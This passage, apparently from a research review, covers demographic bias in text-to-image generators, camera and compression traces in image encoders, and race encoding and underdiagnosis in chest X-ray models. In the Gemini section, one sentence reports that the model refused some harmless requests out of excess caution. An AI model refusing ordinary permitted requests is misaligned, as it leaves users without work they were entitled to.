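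This does not show that the captions cause 60–70% of the bias. To test that, researchers would have to change the captions or pictures and retrain the model. LAION-400M predicted Stable Diffusion's bias even though the model was trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B, so a dataset can predict a model's bias without being the one it was trained on. However, the two datasets come from the same web archive and are probably very similar. One of the models that helped create LAION-400M's gender labels also labelled the generated pictures, so shared mistakes could make the match look closer than it is.

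The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The high figures for crime words therefore show an imbalance in the data, but this study does not establish that models reproduce it.

### The remaining 30–40%

Indirect co-occurrence could explain some of the remaining variation. For example, captions with "florist" might rarely accompany pictures of people but often mention weddings, while other captions with "wedding" accompany pictures of women. A model might then associate florists with women, a connection that a count of direct pairs would miss. Girrbach and colleagues leave this for future work.

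The relationship may also be nonlinear, for example if a small imbalance barely affects a model but a large one affects it strongly. When the researchers fitted curves instead of straight lines, R² rose by only one to three percentage points, so nonlinearity seems to explain little of the gap.

They also mention amplification, where a model exaggerates the imbalances in its data. R² is a poor way to detect it, because if a model made every imbalance 50% larger, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. R² would fall only if the amplification varied between words.

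Some of the gap may come from labelling mistakes or from differences between the two LAION datasets. Stable Diffusion also relies on a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, so some of the model's associations may come from the images and captions used to train CLIP, which are not public.

### The bias amplification paradox

A model that learns to reproduce its training data should reproduce the imbalances in that data at their original size, so it is puzzling when a model amplifies them. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated why Stable Diffusion seems to do this. They compared training pictures with generated ones for 62 occupations, using four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and 500 pictures for each combination of occupation and prompt.

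If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women, but only about 10% of the generated ones did. Women's share was therefore 25 percentage points below an even split in the training pictures and about 40 points below in the generated ones, an amplification of about 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

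The researchers found that much of this came from a difference between captions and prompts. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender, so it is fairer to compare the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions don't mention it either. In those training pictures, 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the generated ones.

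Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. A caption with "president" may refer to the head of a company or a sports club, but the model usually generated a head of state from the prompt. To reduce this mismatch, the researchers selected the captions most similar to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
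| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

Most of the apparent amplification disappeared, but the last figure still differs significantly from zero, and it rises to 2.05 for captions without gender words. With similar captions that did not mention gender, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The word "portrait" apparently still made a difference, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

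Someone who types only "engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures contain, because the women are mostly in pictures whose captions identify them as women. Seshadri and colleagues therefore propose rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. If more pictures of female mechanics had the plain caption "mechanic", the model might draw women more often when nobody specifies gender. They did not train a model to test this.

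Captions may also affect variety beyond gender. *GRADE* (2024) measured the variety of pictures from 12 models and found low diversity in all of them, with larger models tending to be less diverse. It attributes the low diversity partly to captions that leave out details. This fits the pattern for mechanics, since people seldom mention what they consider normal.

### Gemini's historical images in February 2024

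When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with captions that stated a gender, it produced a matching picture 98% of the time. Developers can therefore easily counter a model's defaults, without retraining it, by adding a few words to the user's prompt. However, the added words may also override what the user meant.

This seems to be what happened with Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google gave the chatbot a feature that could create pictures of people. Users soon found that it produced false historical images, including female popes. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) describes multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings of unlikely origin. Morris (2024) reported on 22 February, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, that Google had paused the feature after critics,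 including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

A Google senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), explained what had happened the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may want to see more than one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

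Raghavan does not mention hidden changes to prompts, but Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* does. It also says that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had earlier edited prompts in ChatGPT to add gender and racial diversity. The reports make prompt rewriting a likely cause, though Google may also have used other methods.

The goal was reasonable, but the correction did not account enough for context. A varied group is plausible when a user asks for doctors, but depicting German soldiers from the 1940s this way misrepresents history and can offend the people included. Changing the prompt also does not change the underlying model, so its defaults may return when someone uses it without the added instructions.

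Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested whether image generators can show demographic variety where it is appropriate, as for "farmer", without adding it where it is not, as for "pope". They used 60 short descriptions of people. Most of the models rarely added unsuitable variety, but they also showed too little where it was appropriate. Adobe Firefly showed the most variety but made more mistakes with cases like the pope.

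The researchers then had a language model decide which characteristics could vary before it rewrote each prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this method did better on both measures than either the unmodified model or randomly adding terms such as "male" or "female". The result is encouraging, but 60 descriptions is a small sample, and many requests are harder to classify than "pope".

Prompts that ask for diversity don't work equally well on every model. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, they had a strong effect on Google's Imagen 4 and a weak one on DALL-E 3. Grok-2 often overcorrected, replacing one uniform group with another.

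### Audits from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL-E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, using prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". The share of men fell from 86% to 79%, and the share of people classified as white fell from 90% to 67%. Although its images were more varied, the new model also passed more of the tests for historically or otherwise unrealistic changes (97%, up from 92%).

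OpenAI released no comparable demographic figures in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), so the public depends on outside audits for newer models.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that described only a person. Software classified 96% of the people as white. Gemini drew women 94% of the time. GPT drew men 71% of the time, but this share varied widely with the wording of the prompt, from 99% for "a human being" to 28% for "someone".

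The figure for race needs some caution because Balestri's direct measurements of skin colour showed a wider range of tones in Gemini's pictures than the classifier's labels suggest. Makeup and lighting can affect these measurements too. The gender result is harder to attribute to classifier error, since the two models showed opposite defaults when measured with the same software. It also shows that a generator can reverse the familiar male default and still produce very uniform pictures.

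Gender bias in open models has not steadily declined. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to the US workforce. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but 82–99% of the generated scientists were men. Even in occupations historically associated with women, 58% of the pictures showed men. Part of the gap could come from the classifier used to label the pictures, and the workforce is only one possible standard. A company may want pictures that are more balanced than the workforce, and the training data is a better standard for detecting whether a model amplifies bias.

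Counts of men and women also do not show how a generator portrays them. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that specified a person's group, sex and occupation but did not mention looks. Every generator's White faces scored higher on average than its Black and Nigerian faces on both of the main automatic measures of attractiveness.

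The scoring programs could favour White faces, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures, so bias in the programs does not fully explain the larger gap. The photographs are not the generators' training data, however, so this comparison cannot show whether the models amplified a gap in that data.

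The researchers also tested whether such pictures affect decisions. In a simulated hiring task with 570 American adults, some participants saw job candidates with AI-generated faces, and others saw candidates with photographs of real people. Both groups also rated the same 12 real candidates. Participants who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of these candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. The researchers had deliberately chosen very attractive AI faces, so ordinary generated pictures may have a smaller effect. Retouched photographs had no effect, but the retouching was mild. The experiment does not show whether attractiveness or something else about the AI faces caused the difference.

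## Camera and compression traces in image encoders

Besides captions and alt text, a web picture can come with EXIF data, a standard record that cameras and phones write into the image file. It includes the camera's make and model, the exposure, the lens settings and sometimes the GPS location. NIST lists image metadata among the features that may stand in for group membership, so a cautious developer might delete the EXIF data before training.

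Deleting an image's metadata does not change its pixels, which carry traces of the same information. JPEG compression discards fine detail and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, a step called chroma subsampling. Lenses, sensors and sharpening software also leave traces. People rarely notice these traces, but a neural network may detect them.

Many systems share the same few image encoders. Chatbots that accept pictures often use an encoder such as CLIP or Google's SigLIP to turn each picture into numbers, and some image generators do the same with a reference picture. If these numbers carry camera traces, they could affect systems whose developers never had the EXIF data.

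### What encoders retain about the camera

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders of three kinds. Supervised encoders learn to sort pictures into labelled categories. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, for instance by matching altered versions of the same picture. Contrastive vision-language encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match pictures with captions.

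The researchers altered photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, using six JPEG compression settings, three levels of sharpening and three sizes. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output alone, leaving the encoder unchanged. With some contrastive encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for compression, sharpening and resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about these settings.

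The camera used to take a photo can't be changed afterwards, so the team built two datasets to study cameras. FlickrExif contains 356,459 photos with EXIF data from the photo-sharing site Flickr, dating from 2000 to 2024. PairCams contains 730 pairs of photos of the same object or scene from the same angle, one taken with a modern smartphone and the other with an older digital camera.

A photo's subject can reveal what equipment was used. If photographers use long lenses for birds, for example, an encoder that recognizes birds will seem to detect the lens. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each Flickr photo, which left too little to recognize the subject. From the remaining border, the classifier still identified the manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every contrastive encoder and more than 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing. The encoders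 therefore do retain traces of the camera, but these are much fainter than the traces of compression.

For each uncovered photo, the researchers found its ten nearest neighbours, the photos to which the encoder gave the most similar numbers. In one version of CLIP, 70% of these neighbours came from the same type of camera as the original photo (smartphone or not), compared with 59% for SigLIP and 54% for DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. If both types were equally common, about 50% would match by chance. Some of CLIP's excess may reflect what people photograph with their phones, since the subject was visible this time.

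PairCams rules out that explanation. Each encoder was given a photo of an object and had to pick out, from many wrong photos, the one that showed the same object taken with the other type of camera. Every encoder did worse when the wrong photos came from the same type of camera as the given photo. An encoder's score could fall from nearly perfect to below 85%.

### When compression matches the right or wrong answer

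Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces interfere with recognizing what a picture shows. They labelled each test picture based on its nearest neighbours in a collection of labelled pictures.

Suppose the test picture shows a cat. In one version of the test, all labelled pictures of cats have the same compression as the test picture and all other pictures have a different one, so compression points to the right answer. In the other version, the pictures of cats have a different compression and all other pictures match the test picture, so compression points to wrong answers. An encoder that ignored compression would do equally well in both versions. Contrastive encoders showed the largest differences between the two versions, followed by some supervised ones, while self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

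This test is extreme, because the researchers had to prepare a different labelled collection for each test picture. When they assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with one setting for all pictures. The traces reduce accuracy most when they correlate with the content of the pictures. Similarly, a camera could act as a demographic proxy only if camera use correlated with demographic group.

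### Why encoders learn these traces

In the follow-up paper *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. If photos of one subject tend to share camera settings, traces of those settings help predict the label or caption, and an encoder can use them as a shortcut.

About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, the English part of a safety-checked re-release of LAION-5B, still have EXIF data. Sorting their captions into 6,238 topics showed that camera settings differed by topic. Football photos, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Exposure times differed between photos of birds and photos of kitchens.

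To measure how closely settings and topics are related, they used Cramér's V. It ranges from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when the association is as strong as possible. It starts from a table that counts how many images have each combination of topic and setting:

V = √(χ² / [N × (m − 1)]), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

O is the number of images in a cell of the table, and E is the number expected if topic and setting were unrelated. N is the total number of images, and m is the number of topics or the number of settings, whichever is smaller.

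A hypothetical dataset has 100 football photos and 100 landscape photos, and half of the 200 were taken with a long lens. If topic and lens were unrelated, each of the four combinations of topic and lens would contain 50 photos. If 70 football photos and 30 landscape photos were taken with a long lens, each count differs from 50 by 20. Then χ² is 4 × 20² / 50 = 32, and Cramér's V is √(32 / 200) = 0.4. With 58 and 42 instead of 70 and 30, V is 0.16.

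The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each from Re-LAION-2B. A random sample had the natural correlation (V = 0.255). To strengthen it to 0.396, they kept only images from the 40 most common topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. To weaken it to 0.166, they evened out the topics within each combination. They then trained the same type of network on each set with CLIP's method.

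Camera and compression traces consistently misled encoders more under the stronger correlation and tended to mislead them less under the weaker one. Content recognition was also best under the weaker correlation and worst under the stronger one. A classifier's accuracy at recovering the settings from the encoders showed no such clear pattern. The selection also changed which pictures each set contained, but topics common in one set were generally common in the others, so a different mix of subjects probably doesn't explain the result.

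A more tightly controlled experiment with ImageNet supports the same conclusion. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each category one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its pictures received that setting. The encoder relied more on compression as that number increased. When categories and settings were strongly correlated, the encoder became worse at recognizing ordinary test pictures but better at recognizing test pictures that had their category's assigned setting.

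The encoder also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated. It had apparently learned to use faint pixel-level detail in general. If so, a harmless correlation, such as the one between football and long lenses, could make an encoder more sensitive to other traces, including any that indicate a demographic group.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

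One remedy is augmentation, which means randomly altering images during training so that fine detail becomes a less reliable cue. Ramos and colleagues found that it reduced the traces in a CLIP-style encoder, especially those of compression and other processing. In the follow-up, combining colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale worked particularly well.

The other remedy, adversarial training, adds a small layer to a trained encoder to transform its output. Developers first train a classifier to identify each picture's JPEG setting from the transformed output. They then hold the classifier fixed and train the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, and they alternate between the two steps. They also train the layer to push apart the outputs for pictures with the same setting, while keeping each output close to the original to preserve information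 about the content. Developers need no EXIF data for this, because they can compress the pictures themselves at known settings.

The table shows results for a network trained on ImageNet. The compression gap is the difference in accuracy between tests where compression points to the right answer and tests where it points to a wrong one. The camera gap is the difference in how well the network finds the matching photo when the wrong photos come from one type of camera rather than the other.

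| | Compression identified | Camera make identified | Content recognized | Compression gap (points) | Camera gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Augmentation | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial training | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Together, the remedies removed almost nine tenths of the compression gap and more than half of the camera gap, but lowered recognition by 1.7 points. Some traces remained, since a classifier could still identify the settings more often than by guessing (17% for compression and 11% for camera make).

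Adversarial training also made released encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, less sensitive to camera and compression traces without making them worse at recognizing content. Many became better at recognizing unusual pictures such as sketches, though encoders that were not very sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2, sometimes became worse.

Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders highly sensitive to these traces were noticeably better at telling AI-generated images from real photos. Removing the traces from a shared encoder could therefore weaken fake-image detectors that rely on it.

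### From camera traces to demographic bias

Neither team measured demographic bias, and a correlation between football and long lenses is not evidence about race or income. Camera traces could cause demographic bias only if they differed between demographic groups and changed a generative model's output in a way that affects people.

If people in a poor region mostly use cheap phones, and photos from those phones often appear online with captions about poverty, a chatbot might describe a portrait taken on a cheap phone less favourably than one of the same person taken on an expensive phone. An image generator that receives only text could also learn to give pictures of some groups the graininess and compression of cheap phone photos. Both outcomes are plausible, but direct evidence for either is hard to find.

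### Whether traces differ by income and region

Camera type probably varies with income because of camera prices, and some X-ray machine settings correlate with patients' race. But no one seems to have directly measured how camera type or compression varies with income or region in the ordinary photos used as training data.

Researchers could test part of this link with at least one dataset, by measuring how well the camera used predicts a person's ancestry. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photos of 1,981 people, used with their consent. The photos come from 81 countries and areas and 785 camera models. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the camera's make, model and settings come from the EXIF data, while the people in the photos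 reported their own ancestry and skin tone.

FHIBE might understate the link, though, because its images had to come from devices released in 2011 or later with at least eight megapixels, which excludes many of the cheapest and oldest cameras. Participants also had to pass an English test.

There is more evidence about location, but it comes mainly from captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined the captions of pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and cars, in three large datasets. Of the captions that indicated a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 3.8% to African countries. A country's share correlated closely with the size of its economy (0.82), but in Re-LAION-2B it correlated only weakly with economic output per person (0.22), so these figures are a poor indicator of the wealth of the people in the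 pictures.

Basu and colleagues used captions partly because image metadata often lacks reliable location information, so GPS tags are unlikely to be a widespread proxy in such datasets. But a picture can reveal its location without a tag. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) removed all EXIF data from street photos and asked models to work out the location from details such as signs, house numbers and lighting.

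The system in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) prompts the model to identify which version of Google's camera car took a Street View picture, because this helps narrow down the region. Capture equipment can therefore be a proxy for location, at least when one company sends different cars to different countries. But features of the car are visible in the picture, unlike the traces that the encoder studies examined.

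*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) found that the accuracy of six object-recognition systems varied with household income in Dollar Street, a collection of photos from homes around the world. The relationship also appeared within India, so differences between countries cannot fully explain it. Cameras might contribute, but the study does not establish this, and the objects and rooms in poorer homes may also look different.

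Region and income are hard to separate in this collection. According to the counts in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), 55% of the collection's African pictures come from low-income homes, compared with none of its European ones. A study of camera traces would have to separate the effects of region and income from those of the camera.

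### Whether generators respond to the traces

In an additional experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained encoders on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality compression. Although these pictures never passed through a camera, the encoders were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real photos. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion imitates the traces that accompany each subject in its training data.

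There may also be a simpler explanation. In the ImageNet experiment, encoders became almost insensitive to compression when the training pictures had random compression levels. The Stable Diffusion pictures all had the same level, so training on them may not have taught the encoder to ignore compression. The ImageNet experiment was also limited to general ImageNet categories and did not cover demographic groups.

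A generator can learn from location data if developers supply it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GPS as a Control Signal for Image Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 502,000 photos from Manhattan and 315,000 from Paris, with captions and the GPS coordinates from the EXIF data. The same prompt then produced different images depending on the coordinates. For "bagel", the model produced a modern-style sculpture at the coordinates of the Museum of Modern Art and an impressionist-style painting at those of the Metropolitan Museum.

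Neighbourhoods differ in income and race, so an image generator that takes GPS coordinates as input might also draw different people at different coordinates. Feng and colleagues scored how well the pictures matched the place and the prompt, but did not measure who appeared in them. Their training photos were largely tourist photos, which may contain little information about residents. Ordinary image generators do not take GPS coordinates as input.

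Naming a country in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Basu and colleagues asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for cars in India, it tended to produce old and dilapidated ones, although real photos showed a much wider variety. Because the prompt named India, no camera trace was needed to produce this stereotype.

Compression can also harm groups unequally without acting as a proxy. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, found that common compression methods reduced face-recognition performance more for some groups, by up to 34.55% for darker skin tones. Turning off chroma subsampling reduced the false match rate by up to 15.95%. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested neural networks that compress a face into very little data and then reconstruct it, which is closer to image generation. All the models showed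 a bias in skin type for the African group. In both cases, compressing everyone's photos the same way would not ensure equal results.

Bias in an encoder can also come from sources other than the camera. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. When they covered the person in an indoor photo, CLIP identified the setting more accurately, especially for people of African ancestry. The uncovered background still contained the camera's traces, so at least part of the error must have come from the visible person.

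To test whether cameras add to such bias, researchers could photograph the same people with cheap phones and expensive cameras, much as in PairCams, and compare how a model describes or edits the two versions. If the results differed, they would also need to know which groups use which cameras. In the meantime, developers could adopt augmentation, since it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the ImageNet test and improved recognition of unusual pictures.

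## X-ray machine settings as a stand-in for race

Research on ordinary photos has not yet shown that camera traces differ between demographic groups. Chest X-rays offer better evidence because some hospital datasets record both the patient's race and how staff took the image. Most studies use two of these datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford.

### Race recognition in medical images

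Radiologists have long assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists tried to do so with 480 chest X-rays and did barely better than guessing.

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do this and also tested them on images from other datasets. They measured performance by AUC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

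The team then tried to predict race from simpler information that might explain this result.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also recognized race in X-rays with no sign of disease, and in X-rays from which the researchers had removed information about bone density. One ninth of an image was usually enough, and the networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The information therefore seems to be spread across the image.

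### Missed disease and the shared threshold

A model's ability to recognize race matters more because models do not diagnose every group equally well. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often a model wrongly labels a sick patient's X-ray "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, this underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The opposite error, failing to label a healthy patient's X-ray "no finding", tended to be rarer in the same groups. The models were therefore more likely to label these patients healthy, whether or not they were sick, rather than just less accurate for them.

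Differences between the patients explain some of this. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) report that 38% of the images of Black patients in their MIMIC-CXR sample had no finding, compared with 31% for White patients. Black patients were also a few years younger on average. When the researchers resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease rates, the gaps shrank but did not disappear.

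A diagnostic model usually gives each image a score and reports a disease if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose one group's scores are all slightly lower. The model may still rank that group's sick patients above its healthy ones as well as it does in other groups, but more of the sick patients will score below the threshold.

Chest X-ray models usually seem to rank images similarly well across racial groups but raise false alarms at different rates. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 models, each of which detects one of 13 findings. Within each hospital, no model showed a significant racial difference in how well it ranked images with the finding above those without it. But in the MIMIC-CXR dataset, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false alarm rates was a median of 12 per 100 images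 without the finding. In CheXpert, it was 6.

Fewer false alarms usually meant more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false-alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but the models detected only 50% of true findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in White patients. The study could not reliably detect smaller differences in ranking, so they may still exist.

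### View position and separate thresholds

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that imaging practices explained race recognition. Their networks also recognized race when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. They noted that patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had gone through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race".

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter studied two chest X-ray datasets in which view position and image processing differed between racial groups. Both factors shifted the predictions of models trained to recognize race. Sutariya and Petersen, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), describe view position as a major contributor to race recognition. They also cite research that predicted race from an image's mix of grey shades,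 without any shapes, which suggests that image processing could matter too.

In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient usually stands and the beam enters from the back. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, it enters from the front, often because the patient is too ill to leave bed. View position is therefore related to illness, and it becomes a proxy for race if racial groups differ in how often they have each view. This is compatible with the equipment tests because one machine may take both views.

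Lotter's remedy was to choose a separate decision threshold for each view. This reduced the underdiagnosis gap without using the patient's race. A hypothetical example shows how it can work. A model wrongly calls 30% of sick patients healthy in PA images and 10% in AP images, whatever their race. In group A, 60% of the sick patients have PA images, and in group B 30% do. The underdiagnosis rates are

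group A: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%
group B: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%.

The six-point gap is the 30-point difference between the groups in the use of PA views multiplied by the 20-point difference in error between views. If new thresholds bring the error to 18% in both views, both groups have the same 18% rate. However, the model then misses more disease in AP images, so a hospital would have to decide whether fewer false alarms in those images justify the additional missed cases.

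Using a separate threshold for each view can remove only the part of the racial gap that comes from view position. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients from the same hospital with the same view, 102 of the 117 models still had significant racial gaps in false alarms. When they also compared only patients of similar age, 88 did, though gaps are harder to detect in smaller groups. They did not test separate thresholds, so their results do not contradict Lotter's.

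Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see serious problems with the alternative of setting a threshold for each racial group. A good threshold is hard to estimate for a small group, and the number of thresholds grows quickly when a hospital combines race with sex, age and insurance. People may also report their race inconsistently. Setting a threshold for each X-ray view avoids these problems, since staff know how they took the image.

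### Other cues in the images

View position may be one of several cues. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. A language model generates candidate differences from small samples, and another model ranks the candidates by how much better they fit one full set than the other.

The team first trained a classifier to recognize race and selected the images it most confidently labelled White or Asian. RadDiff associated the White set with medical devices, such as implanted ports and breathing tubes in particular positions. Seven of the top ten differences for the Asian set described normal findings, compared with none for the White set. Shen and colleagues conclude that race recognition depends largely on non-biological cues, and they link the normal findings to underdiagnosis.

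This conclusion seems too strong. The two sets of images may differ in ways the classifier did not use, and the patients in the Asian set may really have been healthier. On the researchers' own benchmark, RadDiff's top answer was correct only 47% of the time. The system is more useful for suggesting possible cues, which researchers can then test by removing or balancing them.

The signal also seems to depend on place. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that sex and age classifiers trained on American X-rays generalized well to other countries, but race classifiers did not. Local imaging practices could explain this, but so could differences between countries in their populations and in the meaning of racial categories.

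### Encoding a group and using it

A common reply to these findings is that a model that can predict race does not necessarily use it in diagnosis. To test whether a diagnostic network encodes race, researchers often train a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal features. Glocker and colleagues argue that success on this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the diagnosis depends on race.

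A network can encode race without using it to predict disease. Suppose a network has two features, p and q, and calculates its disease score as p + q. If p is one point higher and q one point lower in one racial group, a new layer can recognize the group from p − q, but the disease score stays the same because the two differences cancel out.

Sutariya and Petersen report that, in later work by Glocker's team, diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photos. If so, training on disease labels did little to make the networks more sensitive to race.

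Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnosis, according to a university article reposted by Everyday AI. This is a correlation, and another factor, such as differences in how well the models detect fine detail, could affect both.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether changing the images reduces racial encoding. They trained a diagnostic network on one frontal X-ray per patient from MIMIC-CXR. They then blacked out everything except the lungs and their surroundings (masking), cut the image to a rectangle around the lungs (cropping), or evened out local contrast. The table gives the AUCs on CheXpert, which the network had not trained on. The last column is the average difference between racial groups in disease AUC.

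| | Race | Disease | Racial difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Cropping gave the best compromise, though on MIMIC-CXR it reduced neither race recognition nor the racial difference. Masking removed the most racial information, but it made diagnosis worse and left the racial difference unchanged. This supports the distinction between encoding race and using it, because a network can encode less about race without becoming fairer.

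Even the unchanged network encoded far less about race than Gichoya and colleagues' networks, which were trained specifically to recognize it. Sutariya and Petersen had already taken several precautions, including random changes to the training images, so their methods might help more with a network trained with fewer precautions.

Lotfinia and colleagues provide further evidence that removing racial information from an encoder may not be enough. The median gap in false alarms was about 9 points with publicly available encoders, about 10 with encoders they trained on racially balanced data, and about 9 with an encoder whose weights were random. A gap can therefore appear even when the encoder has learned nothing about race.

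The reply is correct about what race recognition proves, but patients may still be treated unequally. In the example with two views, the model uses only view position, not race, yet it misses more disease in one group.

### Vision-language and report-writing models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, whereas a generative system may answer questions about an X-ray or write the report. Yang and colleagues tested an intermediate case, CheXzero, which matches images with text, as CLIP does, and was trained without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than those of radiologists, and a classifier could recognize Black patients from its features with an AUC of 0.78. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that further training made similar models more accurate but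 did not resolve concerns about fairness.

For models that write reports, the pattern is less clear. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) compared several on MIMIC-CXR, using a score called GREEN that reflects clinically significant errors. LLaVA-Rad, a model specialized in X-rays, averaged 35.8 out of 100, with a gap of 8.0 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. But reports for Black patients almost always scored highest, and several models did worst for White patients, the largest group.

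This may not mean that the models read Black patients' X-rays better. Only 51 test cases were from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients, so chance could strongly affect the gaps. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025) also found that generated reports tend to score lower when the radiologist's report is longer, at least on a measure of matching text. Groups with longer reports could therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to race recognition.

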